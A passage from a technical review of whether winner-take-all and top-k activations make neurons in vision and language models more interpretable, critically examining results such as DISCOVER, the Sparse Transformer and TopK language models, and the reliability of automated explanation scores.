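before choosing the winners, where n is the number of neurons and dᵢ is the share of recent inputs on which neuron i won. The winners pass on their original values. Suppose k/n is 0.1 and β is 1.5. A neuron that won on half of recent inputs has a factor of 0.55, and one that never won has a factor of 1.16. If their pre-activations are 4 and 2, the boosted values are 2.20 and 2.32, so the unused neuron wins and outputs 2.

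Ahmad and Scheinkman wanted all neurons to be equally active to make full use of the layer. That goal conflicts with giving each neuron one meaning, because features are not equally common. If each neuron is meant to be active on 10% of inputs, a neuron for a feature found in 1% of inputs can reach that rate only by responding to other things as well.

A more direct remedy is reinitialization, which gives a dead neuron new weights, for example ones that match an input the layer handles badly.

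Straight-through gradients let losing neurons learn too. Panousis and Chatzis (2023), in *DISCOVER*, draw each block's winner at random with softmax probabilities, so a neuron at 1 beats a neighbour at 2 in 27% of draws. A random draw has no useful gradient, so the backward pass replaces it with smooth shares:

softmax((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that neuron i wins, gᵢ is random noise and τ = 0.67. Without the noise, the shares for 2 and 1 would be 0.82 and 0.18. The next layer receives only the winner's value, but training adjusts both neurons as if each had partly won. The loss also penalises win probabilities that are far from equal, which helps keep every neuron in use.

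### What the early studies measured

Most early evidence for hard competition concerns accuracy, robustness to noise, or forgetting (the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones).

| Study | Test | Hard competition | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Compete to Compute* | Error on digits 0–4 after later training on digits 5–9 | 6.1% | 16.6% (ReLU) |
| Makhzani and Frey | Error of a digit classifier trained on the learned features | 1.35% | 1.60% (best other autoencoder) |
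| Ahmad and Scheinkman | Accuracy on digits, averaged over 11 noise levels | 94.3% | 88.2% (ordinary network) |
| Bricken, Davies and colleagues | Accuracy after learning ten kinds of image, two at a time | 71% | 21% (ReLU) |

None of these gains requires monosemantic neurons. A network forgets less when a new task trains different neurons from the old one, however many meanings each neuron has. Bricken, Davies and colleagues also normalized the weights and removed the biases, and found that their network needed all of these changes.

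Ahmad and Scheinkman attribute robustness to the pattern of active neurons. A random pair of neurons matches a given two-neuron pattern with probability 1/6 in a layer of four neurons, but 1/4,950 in a layer of 100. Noise is therefore unlikely to reproduce a sparse pattern in a large layer, but this argument does not apply to single neurons. On clean digits, their sparse network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (99.09% against 99.31%).

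Makhzani and Frey came closer to studying single neurons by displaying each one's input weights as a picture. With k = 100, the 1,000 neurons learned small fragments of digits. With stronger competition, they learned longer strokes (k = 40) or patterns too large to be parts of a digit (k = 10). But the pictures show only what a neuron responds to most, and nobody counted how many neurons had a clear meaning.

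The best digit classifier kept the 25 largest values (k = 25) in training and the 75 largest at test time. Ahmad and Scheinkman also raised k by half after training, which slightly improved accuracy. Both results suggest that strict competition discards some useful information.

For each digit, *Compete to Compute* counted the neurons that won on at least 90% of that digit's images. Similar digits such as 3 and 8 shared more of these neurons than 1 and 2 did, and training greatly reduced the overlap between digits. A neuron that wins for both 3 and 8 might detect a curve common to both digits, or it might have two meanings.

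In the follow-up, *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) recorded only which neurons in the last hidden layer were active, not their activation values. A simple classifier that compared these on–off patterns made 154 errors on 10,000 digits, against 142 for the full winner-take-all network. Results were similar for maxout (131 against 116) and ReLU (158 against 161).

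The patterns clearly identify the digit, but the neurons could still be polysemantic. For example, four neurons could represent all ten digits in binary, and one of them would be active for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. ReLU networks had the same property, so the result also gives no reason to prefer explicit competition.

### Naming the neurons of a vision transformer

DISCOVER is the main test of whether winner-take-all makes neurons in vision networks easier to interpret. Panousis and Chatzis replaced GELU with stochastic winner-take-all blocks in small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. They trained the networks to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

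The smaller network, with 5 million parameters, had an accuracy of 72.2% with GELU, 72.5% with blocks of two, 71.1% with blocks of 16 and 70.5% with blocks of 24, where only about 4% of neurons are active. The comparison isn't exact, because Panousis and Chatzis trained the competitive networks with fewer artificial distortions of the images after finding that the distortions hurt their performance.

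They then labelled the neurons with an existing method, CLIP-Dissect. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP-Dissect records a neuron's activation on many images and finds the word whose CLIP scores on those images follow the most similar pattern.

For example, suppose CLIP gives "dog" scores of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.20 for pictures of a dog, a car and a cat, and gives "car" scores of 0.14, 0.31 and 0.15. The simplest version of the method multiplies a neuron's activation on each picture by that picture's score for a word, then adds up the results. A neuron with activations (6, 0, 1) gets 2.0 for "dog" and 1.0 for "car", so its label is "dog". A neuron with activations (6, 5, 0) gets 2.55 and 2.39. The method gives each neuron one label however many meanings it has, so this neuron is also labelled "dog", although it responds almost as strongly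 to the car.

The labels can be unstable too. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that a neuron's most common CLIP-Dissect label appeared in only 51% to 67% of repeated runs, depending on the network.

Panousis and Chatzis measured how similar the labels of hidden neurons in the last MLP block were to ImageNet class names. With the same matching method, blocks of 16 scored higher than GELU in all eight combinations of images and word lists. The gains in CLIP's measure of text similarity ranged from 0.0004 to 0.042, on scores of about 0.6. However, hidden neurons have no correct class name. A neuron that detects only fur has a single meaning but would score worse than one labelled with a breed of dog.

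Each neuron in the final layer has a correct label because it stands for one class. Panousis and Chatzis counted how often the method recovered that label and highlighted a gain of 10 percentage points on one set of images. But that gain is over a different architecture, the convolutional network ResNet-50, while the table compares versions of the small transformer.

| Images used for labelling | GELU | Blocks of 8 | Blocks of 16 |
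|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 53.1% | 50.8% |
| Broden | 68.8% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet | 95.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet and Broden | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Average | 78.0% | 78.05% | 77.25% |

DISCOVER gives the last average as 78.3%, which does not match its four figures. Either way, competition made almost no difference. The test is also weak evidence about winner-take-all, since the final layer's neurons get their meanings from the class labels.

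Competition shortens the list of neurons to inspect. On a typical image, about 750 of the 768 neurons in the last GELU block were active, compared with 48 in the network whose neurons competed in blocks of 16. Part of this difference arises because any nonzero output counts as active, and GELU almost never outputs exactly zero. For example, the weakest GELU neurons that Panousis and Chatzis list for one image count as active even though their activations are all −0.17, the lowest value GELU can produce.

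For that image, they found the labels of the most active neurons more relevant in the competitive networks. Yet with blocks of eight, the second most active neuron had the label "a cucumber plant", next to several labels about white fur and plumage. Because the winners are random, the same image can activate different neurons each time. Panousis and Chatzis did not test whether a label predicts a neuron's activations on new images, so DISCOVER does not show whether hard competition reduces polysemanticity.

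### Later vision networks

Top-k can also select among a single neuron's responses. A convolutional network applies each neuron at every position in an image. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) kept only each neuron's strongest responses across these positions. Training this way raised accuracy on images with altered textures from 49.3% to 55.4%.

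They also generated images from an ordinary trained network's activations. Leaving out the strongest responses removed much of the objects' structure but preserved texture. The strong and weak responses of the same neurons therefore carried different information, which is a problem for any label based mainly on strong activations.

Grouping neurons does not by itself separate their meanings. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained vision transformers with a loss that organises neurons spatially. Clusters of nearby neurons became 2.79 times as sufficient for the model's behaviour as random sets of the same size, but the monosemanticity scores of single neurons did not change. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, added a fixed rule for lateral inhibition to image classifiers, which made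 them more resistant to noise but less accurate on clean images. They studied patterns across whole layers, not the meanings of single neurons.

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, did measure single units. They trained a version of CLIP with a much wider output (55,296 numbers per image or text) and applied ReLU to it. In a smaller trial, ReLU gave considerably better accuracy than top-k with k = 512. They suggest that top-k restricted the network from the start of training, while ReLU let sparsity develop gradually. Annealing k addresses the same problem, but their trial did not include it.

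Their measure, called Clarity, is the average similarity between the images that activate a unit. It counts weak activations as well as strong ones, so a unit that responds to both dogs and cars scores lower than one that responds only to dogs. On ImageNet, the sparser of their two full-size models scored 0.559, compared with 0.521 for the better of two sparse autoencoders trained on existing CLIP models and 0.485 for the whole dataset. Average accuracy on standard classification tests was 75.1%, the same as for an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison.

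These units are the model's outputs, not hidden neurons, and Qin and colleagues did not report Clarity for the top-k version. Their results show that a network can learn fairly readable units during training without losing accuracy, but they used ReLU and 72 times as many units rather than hard competition.

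## Language models trained with top-k activations

Few of the studies of top-k in image networks measured whether it gives neurons a single meaning. Three recent projects used top-k to make language models easier to interpret, each making a different part of the transformer sparse. Korznikov and colleagues apply top-k to the neurons of the MLP blocks in their Sparse Transformer. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the residual stream. *Self-Ablating Transformers* describes models that use top-k during training but run as ordinary transformers afterwards. Only the Sparse Transformer permanently changes the activation function of the MLP blocks, so it is the most direct test of whether a top-k activation function reduces polysemanticity.

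### Top-k after ReLU

The Sparse Transformer keeps ReLU and adds top-k after it. In the notation of the opening section, its MLP block computes

MLP(x) = TopK(ReLU(xW₁)) W₂

The main version has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each. Because k is 8, about 0.1% of a layer's neurons are active on any token, and each MLP block's output is a sum of at most eight output vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. They combined seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, with k = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no top-k at all. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to neurons that had almost stopped firing. Even so, 3.5% of the neurons in the main version were dead at the end of training, as were 22.9% in the version twice as wide.

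The final losses roughly follow the formula

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · k^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Lowering k from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and widening the layer by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 cancels the increase. This factor is a rough estimate. The confidence intervals of the two exponents allow values from about 1.9 to 3.0. For the main version, the formula gives a loss of 1.44 instead of the actual 1.466, an error more than half as large as the effect of lowering k from 64 to 8.

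The factor of 2.3 also applies only to making an already sparse model sparser. The main Sparse Transformer, with k = 8, had 8,192 neurons per layer, eight times as many as the ordinary model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their MLP blocks on each token, already widen their layers 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. But a top-k layer has to compute all 8,192 pre-activations before selecting eight, so it saves computation only in the down-projection.

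### How readable the neurons are

The table gives the detection scores for 100 random neurons from each model, with GPT-4o mini writing and testing the explanations.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Detection score | 95% interval | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.065 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.105 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.167 |
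| Sparse Transformer, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.366 |

Korznikov and colleagues report a 43% improvement over the ordinary model with the same loss. This percentage understates the difference because guessing scores 0.5. The Sparse Transformer scores 3.5 times as far above 0.5 as the model with the same loss, and 2.2 times as far as the model with the same width. Extra width alone seems to help a little, though the intervals of the two wider ordinary models overlap. Each row describes a single training run, but the gap is large.

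The result may be compatible with that of Bricken and colleagues, who found polysemantic neurons even when only one could be active at a time. Their explanation depended on neurons being scarce, whereas 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough to give most of the common features in TinyStories a neuron each, because the dataset has the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old.

Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific theme for every one. One responds to planning verbs, one to the lesson at the end of a story and one to loud noises. They show examples near each neuron's maximum activation and at about half and a tenth of it, which is a better check than showing only the strongest examples. The "lesson" neuron keeps its theme at all three levels, and at a tenth of its maximum it still fires in sentences about what a character learned.

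Another neuron is less consistent. Near its maximum activation, it fires on the colon or dash that introduces a surprising sight. At a tenth of its maximum, it also fires on the "it" in "Lily didn't like it" and in a remark that throwing away a telephone was foolish. This neuron is active on 0.45% of tokens, compared with 0.03% for the "lesson" neuron.

A second theme of this kind would barely affect the detection score, because the test is more likely to include texts that activate the neuron strongly. If a neuron activates at 8 on one kind of text and at 1 on another, equally common kind, then on average about one of the ten active test texts would be of the second kind. An explanation that ignored the second kind would score only about 0.06 lower.

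*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* shows that the choice of test examples can change how ordinary neurons compare with transcoder units. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP block using many units, few of them active at once. The neurons scored about as well as transcoder units when the test examples were strong activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activation. Top-k removes many of a neuron's weak activations, but the score doesn't measure how many meanings the remaining activations have.

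### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

If neurons have clear meanings, a person should be able to follow how a few of them produce a prediction. The Sparse Transformer gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Korznikov and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons (a circuit) that reproduces at least 95% of this probability with all other MLP neurons set to zero.

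Eleven neurons were enough to predict the verb "eat". Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others respond to a hungry character, and those in later layers promote verbs such as "eat". Removing all eleven from the full model cut the probability of "eat" to a fifth of its original value. Setting a hunger neuron to a strongly negative value also made "eat" less likely, and made unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

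Over 16 prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and only one prompt needed more than 50. However, a circuit that can reproduce a prediction is not always necessary for it. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons alone gave "mirror" 96% of its original probability, but the full model without those three still gave it 91% of that probability, evidently because other neurons can produce the same prediction.

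As a check, Korznikov and colleagues removed 11 random neurons, which hardly changed the probability of "eat". This is a weak check. If the prompt has ten tokens, it can activate at most 10 · 5 · 8 = 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons, so a random set of 11 would usually contain no active neurons.

They also give no circuit sizes for the ordinary models, so it is unclear how much of the simplicity comes from top-k. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did compare circuit sizes, but for models whose weights are mostly zero. They found circuits about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss.

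### Compressing a sparse layer

The superposition hypothesis implies that an ordinary layer is a compressed version of a wider, sparser one. Researchers tested this idea in toy models with invented features, and the Sparse Transformer made it possible to test it with features that a model had learned from text.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller layer to produce the same outputs as one of its layers when given the same inputs, a procedure called distillation. The smaller layer had 1,024 neurons, an eighth of the original number, and did not use top-k. It imitated the original fairly well, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

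To find which neurons in the small layer corresponded to each sparse neuron, they averaged the small layer's activations over the tokens on which that sparse neuron was active. About 20 small-layer neurons accounted for 80% of the total for each sparse neuron. In the opposite direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total for each small-layer neuron. These numbers are consistent, since the sparse layer has eight times as many neurons as the small layer and 20 · 8 = 160.

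For example, one neuron in the small layer mixes four main sources: one fires on "own" and promotes body parts, one fires on "they" and promotes verbs, one fires on "together" and promotes words such as "again", and one fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time. The weights also reflect the mixture. A small-layer neuron's weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the weighted average of its sources' weights, compared with 0.15 when the sources were shuffled.

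The figure of 150 probably overstates how many features each neuron mixes. Up to eight sparse neurons are active on each token, so if a neuron in the small layer followed only one of them, this measure would still link it to the others. The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons which often fire together share neurons in the small layer, because averages over largely the same tokens will be similar whatever the small layer does.

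The small layer also has fewer neurons than the original and no top-k. Distilling into a layer with 8,192 neurons and no top-k would separate the effects of these two differences. An ordinary model of that width had a detection score of 0.667, which suggests that having enough neurons would not by itself make them readable. Still, the test shows that a polysemantic layer can approximate the same function as a much more readable one.

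Because the Sparse Transformer's units are known, researchers can also use it to test methods that decompose activations after training. Its MLP output is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed set, which is exactly the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. Korznikov and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 8,192 directions, eight of them active at a time, to match the real MLP layer. They then found the learned direction closest to each neuron's output vector.

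The average cosine similarity was 0.465, where a perfect match would give 1 and the best of 8,192 random directions would give about 0.24. A transcoder reached 0.709. An autoencoder can therefore miss the units a model computes with even when the autoencoder's assumptions hold, which is a reason to try building readable neurons into the model itself.

### Top-k on the residual stream

Takahashi and colleagues apply top-k to the residual stream at the end of each layer except the last two. Because top-k selects individual coordinates, it gives the stream a privileged basis. Each sparse layer can pass on only 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 values for each token, whereas the Sparse Transformer's residual stream stays dense.

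They phased in this constraint over the first fifth of training. With f as an elementwise activation function such as ReLU, and α falling from 1 to 0, a layer's output is

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · TopK(f(x))

When α is 0.3, for example, a losing value of 2 still contributes 0.6. The largest models had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. They were trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages, which makes them a more realistic test than models trained on children's stories.

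**Token entropy** measures how widely a coordinate's activation is spread over the vocabulary. If token d accounts for a share p_d of the total activation, the entropy is −Σ p_d ln p_d. A coordinate that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.4, and one that responds equally to all 32,000 tokens has an entropy of 10.4. In the 24-layer models, coordinates in the top-k layers averaged between 6 and 7, while those in the standard model averaged about 9.4 in the early layers and 8 to 9 near the output. An entropy of 6.5 corresponds to an even spread over about 665 tokens, and 9.4 to an even spread over about 12,000.

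These coordinates are clearly more selective, but each may still have more than one meaning. For example, a coordinate that responded only to "cat" and "Korea" would score 0.7. Part of the drop in score also comes directly from top-k, which sets an average coordinate to zero on 94% of tokens when the width is 1,024. A coordinate that responded equally to an arbitrary sixteenth of the vocabulary would score 7.6. The standard model is also a poor comparison because its coordinates are arbitrary axes.

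**Semantic entropy** is meant to show whether the tokens that activate a coordinate are related. Takahashi and colleagues took the tokens with the highest average activation and computed the similarity between each pair's embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent tokens. They sorted the similarities into 1,000 bins, giving common tokens more weight, and computed the entropy of the histogram. Semantic entropy averaged 3.0 to 3.7 in top-k layers and 4.3 to 4.4 in the standard model.

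However, the histogram's entropy depends on how varied the similarities are, not how high they are. If only pairs of different tokens are counted, three equally common, unrelated tokens whose pairwise similarities all fall in the bin around 0.02 would score 0, the best possible result. Three animal names with similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would score worse, at log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6. Top-k's lower scores are therefore weak evidence that its coordinates have coherent meanings.

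Steering gives more direct evidence about what some coordinates do. Takahashi and colleagues picked coordinates with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand and added a constant to one at a time while the model wrote a story. Raising the "science" coordinate produced a story about scientists, while raising the "number" coordinate produced a nearly meaningless string of number words. They could also follow a coordinate through the network, because its index stays the same from layer to layer. At first, the "work" coordinate responded to that word only in the lower layers, but later in training it did so in nearly all layers.

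These are selected examples. The paper calls the model's interpretability comparable to that of sparse autoencoders, but does not test any autoencoders alongside it.

### The cost to performance

Takahashi and colleagues' results contradict their conclusion that top-k does not materially harm their models, and their report of "only small drops" on the ARC school science tests. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the 24-layer models at both widths.

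| Test | Guessing | Standard, 1,024 | Top-k, 1,024 | Standard, 2,048 | Top-k, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | – | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 56.3 | 30.5 | 64.1 | 32.6 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 32.1 | 26.0 | 37.5 | 27.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 24.1 | 22.6 | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 27.8 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 53.2 | 52.3 |
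| LAMBADA | near 0 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 38.8 | 35.1 |

On ARC-Easy, the top-k model's accuracy is 26 points below the standard model's at the smaller width and 31 points below at the larger, a loss of about four fifths of the standard model's margin over guessing at each width. The two models score similarly mostly on tests where the standard model is close to guessing. On LAMBADA, however, the standard models score well above chance and the top-k models nearly match or beat them.

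The rise in perplexity corresponds to 0.24 nats at the smaller width and 0.22 nats at the larger. Both figures are over 20 times the gap of about 0.01 nats between most SoLU and standard models. At both widths, a standard model with eight layers has lower perplexity than the top-k model with 24.

Widening the residual stream recovers a top-k model's perplexity but not its accuracy. The wider top-k model has about the same perplexity as the narrower standard model (11.63 against 11.76) but scores 32.6% on ARC-Easy, compared with the standard model's 56.3%. An eight-layer top-k model with a width of 8,192 reached only 39.1%, while an eight-layer standard model with a width of 1,024 reached 50.0%.

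Sparsity may not be the main cause of the loss in performance. In eight-layer models with a width of 1,024, perplexity was 14.67 without top-k, 15.81 with k = 512 and 16.13 with k = 64. Most of the increase therefore occurs even when half of the coordinates can stay active. The problem might be applying any activation function to the residual stream, since ReLU, for example, would erase all its negative values. The accuracies from the same comparison cannot be used to test this explanation because they seem to contain copying errors. Those for k = 8 and k = 64 are identical on all six tests, and those for k = 128 are identical to the standard model's.

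### Top-k only during training

*Self-Ablating Transformers* tests whether a constraint applied only during training can have a lasting effect on a model. During training, extra weights give every neuron and attention unit a relevance score for the current input, and a mask switches off all but the k highest-scoring units. The model processes each text both with and without the mask, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. After training, the researchers remove the extra weights and the mask, so any number of neurons can be active.

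As in DISCOVER, the backward pass replaces the mask with softmax shares. It first divides the scores by the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest. With scores of 3, 2, 1.5 and 0 and k = 2, the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), the gap is 0.5 and the shares are about (0.84, 0.11, 0.04, 0.002). The highest-scoring unit outside the top k always gets 1/e, or about 37%, of the share of the lowest-scoring unit inside it, so it keeps learning. The published formula also subtracts a threshold from every score, but this has no effect because adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output.

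In the local version, each transformer block selects its own units. In the global version, the model first processes the whole input and then selects units for all blocks at once. The researchers trained models of about three million parameters on TinyStories. The table shows the standard model and four of the eight variants.

| Model | Connections in circuit | Active autoencoder features | Perplexity | L1 norm |
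|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79 | 7.22 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
| Global, k = 8 | 70 | 5.22 | 6.97 | 0.74 |
| Global, k = 2 | 30 | 4.57 | 6.66 | 0.73 |
| Local, k = 4 | 30 | 4.01 | 6.58 | 0.76 |
| Local, k = 2 | 54 | 4.90 | 6.55 | 0.71 |

The circuit is for a task in which the model must identify who receives something. For example, it should complete "Then, Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a ball to" with "Anna". An algorithm finds the circuit by deleting connections that have little effect on the output, and a smaller circuit suggests a more localised computation. But a model that is bad at the task might also have fewer connections that matter, and the paper does not give each model's accuracy. Circuit size also does not fall steadily as k decreases. The local models' circuits have 36, 30, 54 and 36 connections at k = 8, 4, 2 and 1, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

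In the constrained models, the autoencoder needed fewer active features to represent the outputs of a late MLP block. The average explanation score over all neurons, the measure most relevant to polysemanticity, rose from 0.41 to 0.46 in the global model with k = 2, the only variant scored this way. This modest gain came with a 16% rise in perplexity. Across the eight variants, perplexity rose by 13% to 22%.

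The researchers were surprised that the constrained models seemed less sparse, with L1 norms of 0.62 to 0.76 compared with 0.44. They conclude that specialisation matters more for interpretability than overall sparsity. However, the paper describes this measure inconsistently, as the norm of the activations in the introduction and as a normalised sum of the model's weights in the methods section.

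In either case, a higher L1 norm does not imply less sparsity, because the norm also grows with scale. For example, the activations (2, 0, 0, 0) have a higher L1 norm than (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), 2 compared with 1.6, even though they have only one active neuron instead of four. Counting the active neurons would have measured sparsity directly. A fall in sparsity would not be very surprising, since nothing forces neurons to be inactive once the mask is removed.

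### How far to trust the automated scores

The case for top-k neurons rests largely on scores that one language model gives to explanations written by another, and these scores depend on details of the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the test texts, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices affected the scores of sparse-autoencoder features more than the design of the autoencoder did.

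Detection was the most stable of the four kinds of score examined. On one model, its average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. This spread of 0.033 is much smaller than the Sparse Transformer's lead of 0.20 over an equally wide ordinary model. Scores of single features were far less reliable than these averages. The ten highest-scoring features in one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten in another about as much as chance would predict.

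The average explanation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705 across the same collections. The gain of 0.05 in *Self-Ablating Transformers* is small by comparison, although that paper used the same test for both models.

A high score may also be weak evidence of what a unit has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns were held at or near random values during training. These scored 0.87 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights often scored about as well as those trained on real language models.

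The Sparse Transformer avoids one of these problems, because its neurons are part of the model's computation. But its score of 0.866 is about the same as that of the partly random autoencoders. The two are also similarly sparse, with 0.2% of the autoencoders' units (160 of 73,728) active at a time and 0.1% of the Sparse Transformer's. The scores come from different models and texts, but they raise the possibility that a very wide, very sparse layer scores well almost regardless of what it learns. Comparing the Sparse Transformer with ordinary models could not test this, because none of them was sparse. A better control would be a Sparse Transformer whose input weights W₁ stay at their random starting values.

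The way test items are built can also give away answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing, a test in which some tokens in a text are marked and a language model judges whether they fit the explanation. In a public set of such tests, the items that did not fit tended to have more marks. A rule based on how many marks these items had, without access to the explanation, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Detection uses texts without marks, so this shortcut cannot explain the Sparse Transformer's score.

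A scorer can also raise the explanation score by recognising which texts strongly activate a neuron, without identifying which tokens activate it, because the test sets mix these texts with random ones. For 400 neurons from OpenAI's original study, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the five most activating texts and 0 elsewhere. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

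GPT-4 did not have access to this cue, and Chen did not show that any published ranking was wrong. The result means that a high score alone is poor evidence for an explanation. A simple safeguard is to also score each unit with another unit's explanation, which should give a result near chance. None of the three top-k papers reports this check.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave a language model an explanation of a feature and three texts, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Across more than 600 sparse autoencoders, the rankings were exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of the activation, and 64.1% for the rest. In autoencoders that use top-k, the figures were 59.2% and about 64%. If the same holds for top-k neurons, those with the largest share of the activation are harder to explain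 than a random sample suggests. The Sparse Transformer's neuron for surprising sights, which fires far more often than its "lesson" neuron, is a possible example.

The training text may matter more than any of these details. TinyStories is full of stock phrases, and several of the 20 neurons that Korznikov and colleagues inspected respond to phrases such as "from that day on" and "made sure". Such neurons are easy to describe. Ordinary text has many more features, most of them rare, and covering them might take far more than 8,192 neurons per layer. The models trained on web pages provide no evidence about this, because they apply top-k to the residual stream and leave the MLP neurons unchanged.

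## Language models that differ only in their activation function

SoLU and top-k make the neurons in a layer compete. A simpler experiment changes only the elementwise activation function, to test whether its shape matters by itself. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) does this with language models the size of GPT-2 small, which have 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. The standard version uses GELU, and others use ReLU, sigmoid or softplus. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth function that resembles ReLU but is always positive.

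Each model trained on the same schedule for one pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Oskin trained eight GELU models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three did worse, at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Oskin excluded these three before comparing the models' readability. The exclusion was important because all three scored as more readable than any of the other five. Two of them had nearly collapsed to one or two independent directions in one layer, and a model that represents less variety is easier to predict.

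The GELU model differs from the ReLU, sigmoid and softplus models in its attention layers as well as its MLP activation function. Only the other three models apply a sigmoid to the values that attention moves between tokens. Comparisons among those three therefore isolate the effect of the MLP activation function better than comparisons with the GELU model.

### Predicting a neuron's inputs from its weights

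Oskin measures how well a neuron's input weights identify the tokens that activate it. For each of 512 common tokens, Oskin puts the token at a fixed position in 16 texts and averages the MLP block's input vectors at that position. The dot product of this average with the neuron's input weights determines the token's predicted rank. Oskin then puts the same tokens into 16 other texts and ranks them by the neuron's actual average activation.

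The score compares the top K tokens on the two lists, where a random list scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1:

score = (share of matches − K/512) / (1 − K/512)

If five of the top eight tokens match, the score is (0.625 − 0.016)/(1 − 0.016) ≈ 0.62. With K = 256, a random list gets half the tokens right, so a list that gets 45% right scores −0.10.

Using the layer's own average vectors makes a large difference. When Oskin instead compared a GELU neuron's input weights with the model's output vocabulary, the comparison identified only 7% of the neuron's top eight tokens.

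### How GELU reverses the order

The dot product of a neuron's weights with an average vector equals the neuron's average pre-activation. Ranking tokens by this dot product therefore ranks them by average pre-activation, while the test ranks them by average activation. The activation function can make the two rankings differ.

GELU falls as its input rises to about −0.75, where it reaches its minimum of −0.17, and then rises. If a neuron has a pre-activation of −1 for one token and −2 for another, its output is therefore lower for the first token, even though its weights produce a higher pre-activation for that token.

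| Function | Activation at −1 | Activation at −2 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | −0.159 | −0.046 | Reversed |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | Tied |
| Sigmoid | 0.269 | 0.119 | Preserved |
| Softplus | 0.313 | 0.127 | Preserved |

In three of the good GELU models, 60% to 62% of pre-activations were below −0.75, so the reversal affects most inputs. But all the activations in this range lie between −0.17 and 0, so the reversal mainly changes the order of tokens to which the neuron barely responds. It should have less effect on a list of the eight tokens that activate the neuron most strongly.

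To isolate the effect, Oskin applied other functions to the pre-activations of trained GELU models before averaging, without retraining the models. Ranking tokens by average pre-activation predicted the top eight with a score of 67% for GELU, 96% for softplus and 99% for sigmoid. For the top 32, GELU's score fell to 55%, while the other two scores stayed about the same.

The scores for softplus and sigmoid are not exactly 100% because averaging can also change the order of the tokens. If one token has pre-activations of 1 and 1 in two texts and another has 3 and −1.5, their averages are 1 and 0.75. After softplus, the averages are 1.31 and 1.63, so the second token ranks higher.

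### Results after retraining

A model trained with another function could learn quite different weights, so Oskin also measured the retrained models.

| Activation function | Score for top 8 | Score for top 256 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 58.9% | −9.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Softplus | 80.0% | 82.4% |

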